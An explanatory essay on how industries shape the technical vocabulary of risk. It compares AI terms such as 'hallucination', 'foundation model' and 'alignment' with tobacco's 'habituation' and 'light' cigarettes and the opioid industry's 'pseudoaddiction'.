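# Corporate influence over the technical vocabulary of AI risk

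## How an industry's word becomes a technical term, and how to test it

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems coined or popularised much of the technical vocabulary people use to discuss AI's risks, as other industries had done for their own products. The choice of words matters because the same event usually has several possible names, and each name brings some causes, culprits and remedies to mind before others. This effect is called framing.

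Suppose a chatbot answers a legal question by citing a court case that does not exist. Calling the answer an "error" leaves the cause open and draws attention to correcting it. "Hallucination", which ordinarily means perceiving something that is not there, suggests a brief mental lapse inside the machine, without implying that anyone outside it is to blame. "Fabrication" implies that somebody made the case up, perhaps on purpose, and the natural response is distrust. A "defect" is a fault in a product, which has a manufacturer, and the remedies are repair, recall and compensation.

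Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026) reports that researchers at the university object to "hallucination" because they think it suggests a simple, human-like mistake, when they see a systemic error for which a company should answer. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject even "mistake" and "make up" as too human. Catalogues of AI harms also use different terms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a heading for "false or misleading information", while *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts the harms that people describe on social media, lists "hallucinations" as a separate category among the harms specific to new AI systems. A researcher who starts from the broad heading may well compare chatbots with other sources of falsehood, while one who starts from "hallucinations"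 will probably compare chatbots with each other.

Most of the disputed terms concern language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a stretch of text, as *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains. It writes by adding a likely word and predicting again. Likely text can be false, so a model can produce a well-formed citation of a legal case that doesn't exist. A large language model has a great many parameters, the internal numbers that its developer adjusts by training it on text at the scale of the web. The companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called AI laboratories, or labs. They use these models to build chatbots and AI agents, which are language models with software tools and instructions to carry out tasks in many steps. Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks,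 which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark can supply an operational definition, which specifies how to measure the thing being defined. For example, "reading comprehension" can be defined as the share of questions on a particular list that a model gets right.

### From research paper to statute

A term that ends up in law has often passed through a research paper, a company's product documents and the press, though not always in that order, and many terms never become law. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces the early part of this route for "chain of thought". Wei and colleagues used the phrase in a research paper for a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. They left open whether the model was actually reasoning, though they wrote in the title that the technique "Elicits Reasoning". The technical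 reports for OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 also used the phrase, and the Qwen3 models have a setting that makes answers longer, whose name includes "thinking" but is too short to include the caveat.

Journalists then reasonably repeat the term, since its appearance in research papers makes it look standard. LaCroix and colleagues, for example, list headlines about "agents" from the days after Google's developer conference in May 2025, where the company promoted "agentic" products. The timing suggests influence but doesn't establish it, because they also cite a New York Times headline from September 2024 that used "agentic".

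"Foundation model" has made it into statute. Stanford University researchers coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, because the same methods worked on images and other data, and "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that the models were unfinished. They also chose "foundation" to suggest the importance of stability, safety and security, but added that they could not yet tell whether this foundation was trustworthy. Readers who see the term without that explanation may assume the models are solid, unaware that the researchers were unsure.

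Legislators then changed the term in different ways. *Lineage Entries*, a set of histories of legal AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, recounts that the European Parliament proposed public disclosures for all foundation models. The EU's final AI Act instead uses "general-purpose AI model", which is close to the name that the Stanford group had rejected. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 covered only the "dual-use foundation model", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation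 model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A figure like this, above which a law applies to a model, is called a compute threshold. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the since-rescinded executive order used the same threshold, and that the EU presumes "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

Under California's definitions, a small foundation model is still a foundation model, but only a very large one is a frontier model. Yet a California Legislature analysis of the bill described "foundation" or "frontier" models alike as the largest and most powerful systems.

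A company can act on a term anywhere along this route. It can coin a term, or spread one that somebody else coined by using it in the product, the manual and the announcement, where users and reporters learn it. Bender and Inie complain that the media have largely let the sellers choose the terminology. A company can also define the term. Google describes AI agents as software with "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt", whereas an agent in the minimal technical sense is a program that maps inputs to outputs, possibly in a loop. Definitions matter most in law. Hemel (2023) observes in *Polysemy and the Law* that drafters can serve private as well as public interests by giving a word a legal meaning that differs from its ordinary one but stays connected to it.

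Senate Bill 53 turned a company practice into a legal requirement. The legislators found that the major developers had already made "frontier AI frameworks", their written plans for managing catastrophic risk, an industry practice, and required every large frontier developer to publish one. In it, the company must describe how it defines its own danger thresholds. The law also requires a separate transparency report, but a company can use a "system card" for this if it contains the required information.

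Influence is least conspicuous in measurement, because a score looks like a plain fact. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of a benchmark called General Language Understanding Evaluation. Headlines announced that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in "natural-language understanding", when it had beaten the score of a group of people, typically paid online workers, on that test. A compute threshold has a similar weakness as a measure of danger. Lenhart and colleagues note that better data and design can make a model more capable without more computation, and that developers may tune their models to stay below the threshold.

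### Strategic polysemy and "glosslighting"

LaCroix and colleagues, two philosophers and a computer scientist, give the fullest account of how such words benefit a speaker. A word is polysemous when it has several related senses. This is usually harmless, because listeners pick the right sense from the context. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when a word has a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one, and the speaker gains from invoking both. "Alignment", for example, suggests moral harmony between AI and human values in public debate, but in the laboratory it usually means something narrower that engineers can measure, such as how well a model's answers match the preferences that people expressed in training. A company that announces progress on alignment gets credit for the broad sense, and if a critic objects that human values are more complicated than that, the company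 can reply that it only meant the narrow one.

The paper calls this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". It means using a redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while still being able to deny that meaning later. The paper compares this to insinuation, in which a speaker says nothing objectionable explicitly and lets the audience infer the rest.

The paper's account does not require any intent to deceive. A researcher may sincerely have only the technical sense in mind. It is enough that outsiders will foreseeably take the word in its everyday sense, and that funding, publication and press attention reward people who use it anyway. The paper compares this to the political dogwhistle, a phrase with a coded second meaning, which can work even when the person repeating it has never heard of the code. It argues that scare quotes and disclaiming footnotes therefore do not excuse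 anyone. The paper is not quite consistent, since in one passage strategic polysemy needs a speaker who intends to convey both senses, and in others foreseeable effects are enough. The weaker version, based on foreseeable effects, is more usable because outsiders can seldom establish what a company's press office intended, but it tends to get lost. Five months after the paper's conference, Simon Fraser University was explaining glosslighting as the use of a glossary to manipulate, and quoting one of its own researchers as saying that the language of AI is "intentionally confusing".

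The linguist Brigitte Nerlich, whose 2001 paper on ambiguity LaCroix and colleagues cite, replied to them in *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (Making Science Public, 2026). Her earlier work had found double meanings mostly useful, for making jokes and for the bonding that comes from sharing them. She accepts that double meanings become manipulative when one side knows both senses and also has more power. On this view the harm depends on the audience, so the word "agent" is harmless among engineers but might mislead a legislator.

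The main weakness of the argument is that it is entirely conceptual. LaCroix and colleagues conclude that terms such as "hallucination" influence funding, regulation and public trust, but their evidence is a close reading of definitions and headlines. Supporting these causal claims would require a careful history of particular decisions or experiments on labels, such as giving one group of readers "hallucination" and another "false output" and comparing what the two groups come to believe.

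The concept also covers a great many terms. The paper's list of suspect terms includes even "attention" and "inference", and the paper concedes that sciences normally start from everyday words and sharpen them, so a double meaning alone is hardly an objection to a term. The proposed replacements are not always better, either. The paper suggests replacing "hallucination" with "output divergence from training distribution", meaning roughly that the model's text departs from the patterns in the text it learned from. But it earlier explains an invented citation as a statistically likely sequence given those same patterns, which would not be a divergence. A model that repeats a popular myth is also wrong while staying close to its training text.

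### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made an older form of the complaint, unrelated to companies, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He attacked what he called wishful mnemonics, where a mnemonic is the name a programmer gives to part of a program. McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He said the researcher should name it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

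McDermott was criticizing his fellow researchers. He admitted to the same faults himself, as Paine (2009) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, and he expected other fields to prove equally bad. He was concerned with self-deception, which discipline may be enough to cure. Discipline is less effective when the speaker profits from the confusion, as Bender and Inie have in mind when they quote the same passage against the sellers of AI. McDermott's test does not forbid any word, however. He held the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", so a program that did understand could be described that way.

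### Five questions to ask of a term

The route from laboratory to law, together with these two critiques, suggests five questions to ask about any term an industry favours.

1. Who coined it, and who spread it? These are separate facts. John Tait, at Cambridge, was writing of "hallucinations" in a text-processing program in 1982, decades before there were AI laboratories to popularise the word.
2. What did it replace? Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence" in 1956, as Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) recalls. Programmers once said that a system which did not do what they intended had a bug. Many would now call it misaligned.
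3. Does it fit the evidence? McDermott's renaming is one way to find out: take the word away and see what the observations still support.
4. What do people measure, blame or do once they have adopted it? Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* observes that responsibility looks more ambiguous if a system "decided" something than if a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.
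5. Could anyone correct it? Senate Bill 53 orders a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". "Foundation model", on which that definition rests, is not on the list for review. Nobody has comparable authority over a word that has settled in the press.

Knowing who coined a term does not settle whether it is accurate. A company has a motive to pick flattering words, but it also tends to know its product better than outsiders do, so its term may be the more exact one. Academics have motives too. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a marketing term from its first use, one that would appeal to a funder and distance the project from cybernetics, a rival programme. A commercial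 motive is a good reason to examine a term more closely, but its accuracy still depends on what the system does, how often it does it, and whether the name would lead someone to expect something else. "Agent" had a legitimate technical meaning in computer science long before Google advertised agents, as LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a given product deserves the word depends on how much it can do without a person directing each step.

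## Tobacco: “habituation” and “light” cigarettes

Lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s exposed many of the American tobacco companies' internal papers, so researchers can compare the companies' public vocabulary with what their staff wrote to one another. Two words had especially large effects. In 1964 a government-appointed committee chose "habituation" to describe smokers' dependence on cigarettes, and the companies relied on that choice in court for decades. "Light" was a marketing word that got much of its authority from an official test.

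### From habituation to addiction

In 1962 the US Surgeon General appointed ten scientists to review the evidence on smoking. Their January 1964 report is best known for concluding that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. In the chapter *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit and Beneficial Effects of Tobacco*, the committee also classed smoking as "an habituation rather than an addiction". It took both terms from definitions the World Health Organization published in 1957. The Surgeon General's 1988 report reversed the classification, using criteria set out in the Office on Smoking and Health's *Introduction, Overview, Summary, and Conclusions* (1988).

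| | Addiction (WHO, 1957) | Habituation (WHO, 1957) | Addiction (Surgeon General, 1988) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | Overpowering; the user will get the drug by any means | A desire but not a compulsion | Strong, often irresistible |
| Dose | Tends to rise | Rises little or not at all | Tolerance is common but not required |
| Physical dependence | Generally present | Absent | Common but not required |
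| Harm | To the user and to society | Mainly to the user, if any | Use despite harm is common but not required |
| Other features | Periodic or chronic intoxication | Use for a sense of well-being | The drug affects mood and reinforces further use |

The 1964 committee went through the WHO's criteria. Many heavy smokers could stop abruptly without significant symptoms. Others became restless, sleepless or anxious, but the symptoms varied so much that the committee did not accept them as a withdrawal syndrome. Nicotine's toxicity limited how far a smoker could raise the dose. The committee also repeated the view, then common among psychiatrists, that addiction came from serious personality defects, and saw little support for the idea that everyone who used tobacco or coffee needed mental care.

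The committee cautioned that its label "carries with it no implication that the habit may be broken easily", but few people outside the field were likely to remember this. The Office on Smoking and Health later pointed out that specialists in 1964 counted cocaine and amphetamines among the habituating drugs. In ordinary English, though, a habit can be as trivial as nail-biting, and the committee compared tobacco with coffee, tea and cocoa.

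By 1988, researchers had learned much more about nicotine withdrawal and tolerance. The WHO had also dropped the distinction between habituation and addiction later in 1964, partly because people could become as strongly attached to cocaine as to morphine. The Office on Smoking and Health argued that cigarettes were addictive even by the old distinction, but its summary of that distinction left out intoxication, the first criterion in the 1957 definition of addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) recounts how Philip Morris relied on that criterion in 1994, arguing that smoking does not intoxicate people and so cannot be addictive. The argument was correct on a strict reading of the 1957 definition, which is a good reason to doubt that the definition was useful.

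The official change was also more gradual than the two dates suggest. The Surgeon General's report of 1979 had already called smoking "the prototypical substance-abuse dependency", and the American Psychiatric Association listed tobacco dependence as a disorder in 1980.

### How far the wording was the scientists' own

Maurice Seevers, a pharmacologist at the University of Michigan, had more influence over the 1964 wording than any other committee member. Mars and Ling (2008) found that he had research funding and a consultancy from the American Tobacco Company when he joined. He gave up the consultancy while he served but, according to a company memorandum, "definitely would like to be re-employed" afterwards. In 1960 he had helped stop the American Medical Association from issuing a statement against smoking.

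Charles LeMaistre, another member of the committee, told Mars in 2006 that the other members had considered smoking addictive. Seevers persuaded them that they could not depart from the WHO's definitions. Yet he had written in 1962 that both terms were "beyond salvage" as scientific descriptions and that scientists should abandon them. He also sat on the WHO committee that replaced the definitions at a meeting in December 1963, after the Surgeon General's committee had finished its text. Mars and Ling could not establish whether he had known the change was coming.

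None of this shows that the company asked for the word. The American Cancer Society had nominated Seevers, and he told the Surgeon General's office about his consultancy. Elias and colleagues call his ties to the industry undisclosed, which does not fit the memorandum Mars and Ling quote. Several committee members smoked, as did 42% of Americans, and "addict" was a harsher word then than it is now. LeMaistre was recalling events from more than forty years before. Mars and Ling call the evidence of industry influence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. The committee chose to apply definitions that came from the WHO. But if LeMaistre remembered correctly, most members signed a classification they did not believe, at the urging of a colleague with a financial tie to the industry.

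### What the companies knew

In July 1963, while the Surgeon General's committee was finishing its report, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, Addison Yeaman, wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and concluded that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. His memo is reproduced in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. Two weeks earlier he had sent a cable, quoted in Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3*, advising that it was "undesirable" to submit company research to the Surgeon General. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) describes how staff at Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, studied and discussed the pharmacology of nicotine from 1962 to 1984.

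The companies disputed the importance of such papers. In *Joint Defendants’ Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*, Rowell, a nicotine pharmacologist, testified that most of them recorded opinions rather than experiments, and that the companies had known nothing about nicotine's addictive properties ahead of public science. He had earned about $175,000 from tobacco litigation by the end of 2004. He has a point about Yeaman's memo, since the research Yeaman quotes just before the remark on addiction concerns stress hormones and body weight. The withheld research also probably would not have changed the 1964 wording, because according to LeMaistre the obstacle was a definition rather than a lack of data. But the case against the companies does not depend on a secret discovery, because they publicly denied something their own senior staff believed. If outside scientists knew just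 as much, the denial is harder to excuse.

The companies had a legal reason to resist the word "addiction". When smokers or their families sued, the companies usually argued that the smoker had knowingly accepted the risk. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, passed on a warning from Philip Morris's lawyers that the companies could not defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. Mars and Ling read the testimony of four of the companies' scientific witnesses and found that such witnesses used the 1964 definitions until Philip Morris changed its position. In 1994 seven tobacco chief executives swore before Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

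Philip Morris admitted in stages that smoking was addictive. In 1997 it conceded to a Senate committee that it was addictive "under some definitions". On its website in 1999, the company acknowledged the evidence of addiction, and in 2000 it said it agreed that smoking was addictive. Elias and colleagues found that executives by then saw legal advantages in the admission, since a company that has warned its customers is less likely to owe them damages.

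In private, the company's scientists still preferred the phrase "smoking behavior". According to a 1996 internal document, calling nicotine addictive "may be good public health" but was not good science. This position was self-serving, but it had some basis. Elias and colleagues note that most addiction researchers now consider social and environmental cues at least as important as nicotine's pharmacology. The company's description of why people smoke was in some respects more complete than "nicotine addiction", but the company had used it for years to deny that smokers were addicted at all.

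### The smoking machine

People who depend on nicotine tend to adjust how they smoke to get the dose they are used to, but the test behind "light" cigarettes did not account for this. *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O’Connor and Sweeney, 2001) describes a machine that draws a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette has burned down to a fixed length. The laboratory then measures the nicotine and the tar, which is the particle matter in the smoke apart from nicotine and water.

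Tobacco industry researchers picked these settings arbitrarily in 1936 to compare the cigarettes of the day, nearly all of which were unfiltered and about the same size. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, published the method as a standard in 1967. As *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior* explains, the standard let people compare products under the same machine conditions but obscured how they compared in actual use.

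By custom, manufacturers called a cigarette "light" if a machine measured about 6 or 7 to 15 milligrams of tar from it. "Ultra-light" cigarettes were below that range and "regular" ones above it. The word therefore had something close to an operational definition, and manufacturers had several ways to meet it. They could make the cigarette burn faster, so that the machine took fewer puffs. They could also lengthen the paper wrapped around the filter, which left some tobacco that the machine did not burn but a person could.

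The most important method was to put one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter. Air enters through the holes and dilutes each puff, which lowers the machine reading. Largely because of such changes, the average reading for cigarettes sold in the United States fell from 21.6 milligrams of tar in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997.

A smoker can undo the dilution by taking a bigger puff. If air from the holes makes up a share *d* of each puff, the puff has to grow by a fraction *d*/(1 − *d*) to contain as much smoke as an undiluted one. The best-selling "light" cigarette, Marlboro Light, had a dilution of 23%, so the machine's 35-millilitre puff contained 27 millilitres of smoke and 8 of air. To make up the difference, the puff would have to grow by 0.23/0.77, or 30%, to about 45 millilitres. The same formula applies to the three other brands for which Kozlowski and colleagues give the dilution.

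| Cigarette | Air in each puff | Smoke in the machine's 35 ml puff | Puff needed to cancel the dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Full Flavor | 13% | 30 ml | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 27 ml | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 21 ml | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 6 ml | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies the average puff was 43 millilitres, so a smoker puffing normally nearly offset the air let in by the holes in a Marlboro Light. Smokers also puffed more often than the machine, waiting an average of 34 seconds between puffs instead of 58. In three minutes the machine takes three puffs of a Marlboro Light and draws about 81 millilitres of smoke. An average smoker takes five puffs in that time and draws about 166 millilitres, about twice as much.

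This calculation is rough, because the averages come from smokers of many brands and a cigarette burns down sooner when someone puffs harder. But *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* reports a direct test with a similar result. Researchers recorded how five people smoked the same brand and programmed a machine to copy them. For four of the five, the yields of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide were almost twice those from the standard settings.

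Bigger puffs alone could not make up for the dilution in the most heavily ventilated brands, since hardly anyone can take a 206-millilitre puff. But smokers could also cover the ventilation holes. David Burns, an editor of the National Cancer Institute review that includes *Cigarette Design*, told CancerNetwork that manufacturers put the holes exactly where lips or fingers would block them.

The industry understood compensation well. In two Philip Morris studies from the 1970s, each with one smoker, the smoker drew nearly 1,400 millilitres from a Carlton, almost five times what the machine would have drawn. A 1978 document quoted by Kozlowski and colleagues describes a "marketing opportunity" in a cigarette that would test low on the machine but deliver more to a smoker.

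### What "light" led smokers to believe

Manufacturers aimed light cigarettes at smokers who worried about their health and presented them as an alternative to quitting, according to *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*. *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother* reports that a quarter of 1,753 South Korean smokers surveyed in 2010 believed light cigarettes were less harmful than regular ones. The word "light" was probably not the only cause of this belief, because diluted smoke does feel smoother, and smokers who found light cigarettes smoother on the throat and chest had about 45 times the odds of thinking them less harmful.

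The belief was wrong. In 1999 the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, asked federal agencies to examine whether machine readings were related to disease risk. The National Cancer Institute's resulting *Monograph 13*, published in 2001, concluded that the risks of smoking had not fallen over fifty years, even though machine-measured tar had dropped by more than 60%.

"Light" was nevertheless hard to challenge because it accurately described the machine reading. A smoker who doubted the word could look up the tar figure in an advertisement and find that it came from a federal method. From 1966 the FTC advised companies that they could generally state such figures without breaking the law on deceptive advertising. Kozlowski and colleagues write that the yields had "the status of official FTC data", although it would be wrong to assume that they reflected what smokers inhaled. Without falsifying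 a measurement, companies could design cigarettes that scored well on a test that left out how people smoke, much as an AI developer can improve a model's score on a safety benchmark that tracks something other than safety.

### The 2006 judgment and the ban

The US government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999, and on August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found them liable for civil racketeering in *United States v. Philip Morris*. The Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her finding that the companies had manipulated nicotine to increase addiction and had misled the public about "low-tar and light cigarettes" so that fewer smokers would quit. But she found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

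Kessler barred the companies from denying that nicotine is addictive and from using words such as "light" and "low tar". An appeals court upheld her ruling in May 2009, as the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling* reports. She also ordered the companies to publish corrections, which finally ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

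The FTC had withdrawn its 1966 guidance in December 2008, before the appeal ruling. In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which banned "light", "mild", "low" and similar descriptors from cigarette packs and advertising unless the Food and Drug Administration approved them. The ban took effect a year later.

Manufacturers renamed the same cigarettes, often after colours. Marlboro Lights, for example, became Marlboro Gold. Smokers learned what the colours meant. In *Their Packaging Has Always Been Like a Power*, an American smoker told researchers that the brands "did away with those words and now it's just indicated by color". Interviews cannot show how many smokers read the packs this way, but experiments confirm that colour alone can affect judgments of harm. *Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent with Framework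 Convention* describes a Scottish survey in which 10- to 17-year-olds thought a plain red pack more harmful than a plain green, white or blue one. In a British survey, people rated branded packs as more harmful than plain white packs, but not more harmful than plain brown ones.

There is less evidence on whether banning the words changed how people smoked. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, a systematic review, covers two studies of smokers before and after national bans. One found no change in how much people smoked or in how many quit. In the other, the share of smokers using "light" cigarettes fell and the share using "regular" ones rose by a similar amount, perhaps only because some people had started calling the same cigarettes by a different name. Neither study can separate the effect of a ban from other changes at the time. The bans also did not cover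 the ventilation holes, so cigarettes once sold as "light" could still feel smoother than the others.

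## Opioids: “pseudoaddiction”

Opioids are painkillers such as morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl. Doctors had long known that they could be addictive, so the companies that sold them claimed that addiction was rare among patients with pain, rather than denying it outright as cigarette makers had. The companies could attribute many of the apparent exceptions to "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who behaved like an addict might only need more pain relief. Two doctors coined the word in 1989 after a single case, and companies later taught it to sales staff, speakers and patients. American opioid prescribing peaked in 2012 at 81.3 prescriptions per 100 people, according to *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions*.

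### The 1989 case

*Opioid pseudoaddiction* (Weissman and Haddox, 1989) describes a 17-year-old with leukaemia who developed pneumonia and chest pain in hospital. His doctors ordered 5 milligrams of intravenous morphine every four to six hours, as needed. For several days he kept asking for more before four hours were up. He was also receiving another opioid, meperidine, for shaking chills during treatment with an antifungal drug, and after a week he began requesting it for chills unrelated to the treatment. He complained of various other aches, but the staff doubted that these pains had a physical cause and wrote in his chart that he was becoming addicted. Walther Global Palliative Care's *I see little wrong with the term “pseudoaddiction”* reproduces much of this account.

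The hospital's cancer pain team disagreed. The pneumonia was an obvious cause of pain, and the morphine was too weak and too infrequent. The team asked the staff to imagine how they would behave in his place, and to tell him that they believed him. It also recommended a strong oral opioid on a fixed schedule, with extra doses for flare-ups and a review every eight hours. His pain was under control within 24 hours. Within several days he needed much less medication, as the pneumonia cleared.

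Weissman and Haddox generalised from this patient to a syndrome with three phases. First, doctors prescribe too little for the pain. The patient then demands more and behaves in ways meant to convince them that the pain is severe. Finally, the patient and the staff stop trusting each other. The treatment is to restore trust and give appropriate pain relief on time.

The patient needed fewer opioids as his lungs healed, which is the most persuasive detail in the case. Someone who wanted the drug for its own sake would probably have kept asking for it. But doctors can get this kind of evidence only when the cause of the pain goes away, and the term "pseudoaddiction" was later applied to patients with chronic pain, which may last for years.

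### Harm from withholding a drug

The title of the 1989 paper calls pseudoaddiction "an iatrogenic syndrome". Iatrogenic harm usually means harm caused by medical treatment, and with opioids the obvious example is addiction to a prescribed drug. Greene and Chambers (2015) point out in *Pseudoaddiction* that Weissman and Haddox inverted this usage, because the harm in their syndrome came from withholding the drug. The inversion is defensible, since a doctor who leaves a patient in pain does cause harm. But it gave conscientious doctors a reason to worry more about prescribing too little than too much.

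Purdue Pharma, the maker of the slow-release oxycodone pill OxyContin, used "iatrogenic" in the older sense to reassure doctors. Until 2001, OxyContin's package insert stated that "iatrogenic 'addiction'" was "very rare" when patients used opioids legitimately for pain (Egilman, Collins et al., 2019). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then made Purdue replace this with a statement that no data established how often addiction occurred.

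### Why a higher dose does not settle the question

Psychiatric Times defines pseudoaddiction operationally, as suspicious behaviour that stops if doctors raise the dose and the pain improves. Greene and Chambers object that addicted patients also stop seeking drugs, at least for a while, once they are given some. Treating opioid addiction with methadone, itself an opioid, relies on this. Pain is also a nearly universal symptom of opioid withdrawal, so a higher dose can relieve an addicted patient's pain too.

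Suppose the behaviour stops in 90% of undertreated patients given a higher dose, and in 80% of addicted ones. If it stops, a doctor who had thought the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of undertreatment at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. The doctor has learned almost nothing, and may have given an addicted patient more of the drug. Nobody knows the real percentages, but raising the dose is a useful test only if they are far apart.

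Raising the dose may not help a doctor distinguish pseudoaddiction from addiction if the drug-seeking behaviour continues, because the doctor can conclude that the dose is still too low. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues, 2024) found that opioid companies also promoted the claim that no dose is too high. A doctor who believed both claims could keep raising the dose without ever diagnosing addiction.

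Some supporters of the concept looked at motives instead. Elander and colleagues applied the standard psychiatric criteria for drug dependence to patients with sickle cell disease. When a patient met the criteria, they called it pseudoaddiction if the patient was trying to control pain, and addiction if not. This method depends on what patients report about their motives, and it fails for patients who have both pain and addiction. Having both is common, although estimates of addiction among patients with chronic pain ranged from 0 to 50% in a review that Greene and Chambers cite.

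### What 224 papers can show

In November 2013 Greene and Chambers searched Medline, an index of medical journals, for "pseudoaddiction" and sorted the papers they found.

| Papers | Number | Disclosed drug-company support |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the concept without adding to it | 206 | 18 |
| Argued for it | 12 | 4 |
| Questioned it | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 224 | 22 |

Nine of the 22 papers with disclosed support named Purdue. Of the six papers critical of the diagnosis, four rejected it as untested. The other two treated it as a social judgment in which a doctor blames either a colleague for refusing opioids ("pseudoaddiction") or the patient for wanting them ("addiction").

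Greene and Chambers concluded that none of the 224 papers had tested the concept. That conclusion depends somewhat on what counts as a test. The title of one of the twelve supporting papers, by Elander and colleagues, refers to "evidence that pseudoaddiction plays a more important role" than real dependence. Greene and Chambers do not explain why they did not count it as a test, but a study that sorts patients by their reported motives assumes the distinction it would need to establish. Psychiatric Times also mentions a large study that had appeared only as an abstract.

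The pattern of funding looks suspicious, but the numbers are small. If the four company-supported papers had been distributed at random among the eighteen that argued about the concept, all four would have been among the twelve supporters about 16% of the time. The counts also don't show whether money changed anyone's mind, since companies may have looked for doctors who already agreed with them. On the other hand, the counts include only disclosed ties. Gupta and colleagues found that David Fishbain, who wrote one of the twelve supporting papers, had been an expert witness for Purdue and did not disclose this in a 2008 article on addiction in pain patients.

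The counts also do not measure prescribing. Greene and Chambers say they cannot tell whether pseudoaddiction helped cause the opioid epidemic or reflected a medical culture that was already changing.

### How companies taught the word

Medical Xpress (2019) reports that Haddox joined Purdue in 1999, ten years after the case report, and stayed until 2019. He had headed an American Pain Society committee that endorsed wider use of opioids. Purdue helped finance the society. At Purdue he was vice president for health policy and a public spokesman, according to CE Central.

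The 1989 paper listed no company support and appeared seven years before OxyContin went on sale. These facts do not support the common charge that the industry invented the word. Queen's University (2024), for example, quotes the pharmacologist Adriane Fugh-Berman, who describes "creating the term pseudoaddiction" as one of the strategies that distracted doctors from their patients' addiction. Haddox's later job is a reason to look closely at how the word spread, but not evidence that Purdue helped coin it.

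There is much better evidence that companies spread it. The Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Teva and Allergan Documents* (2024) describes papers from Cephalon, a maker of fentanyl products that Teva later bought. A 2008 quiz for Cephalon's sales staff included questions on what pseudoaddiction was and how it differed from dependence and tolerance. In 2007 a communications agency prepared talking points for "key opinion leaders", the influential doctors whom drug companies recruit as speakers and advisers. One set was for doctors and the other for patients, and both covered pseudoaddiction.

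Both sets also mentioned "pseudotolerance", which a 2005 Cephalon pamphlet for patients defined as needing more of a drug because an illness has progressed, rather than because the body has adapted to it. According to the archive, doctors do not widely use this term. The two terms gave salespeople innocent explanations for a patient who kept demanding opioids and for a dose that kept rising.

In brochure text included in a 2008 FDA filing, Cephalon stated that a patient's attempts to get adequate pain relief "are not signs of addiction or abuse". Weissman and Haddox had described behaviour that could result from either undertreated pain or addiction, but Cephalon ruled out addiction before anyone had examined the patient.

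*Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2005 Cephalon presentation, which estimated that fewer than 100 key opinion leaders influenced hundreds of prescribers. Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that sold a fentanyl patch, wrote in its 2004 business plan that trained speakers "deliver a more consistent and comprehensive message". Purdue also taught pseudoaddiction to its sales staff. Slate Star Codex's *Against Against Pseudoaddiction* quotes a CBS interview with a former sales representative, who was taught in training that the cure was a higher dose and recalled that "we didn't have studies to present to the doctors".

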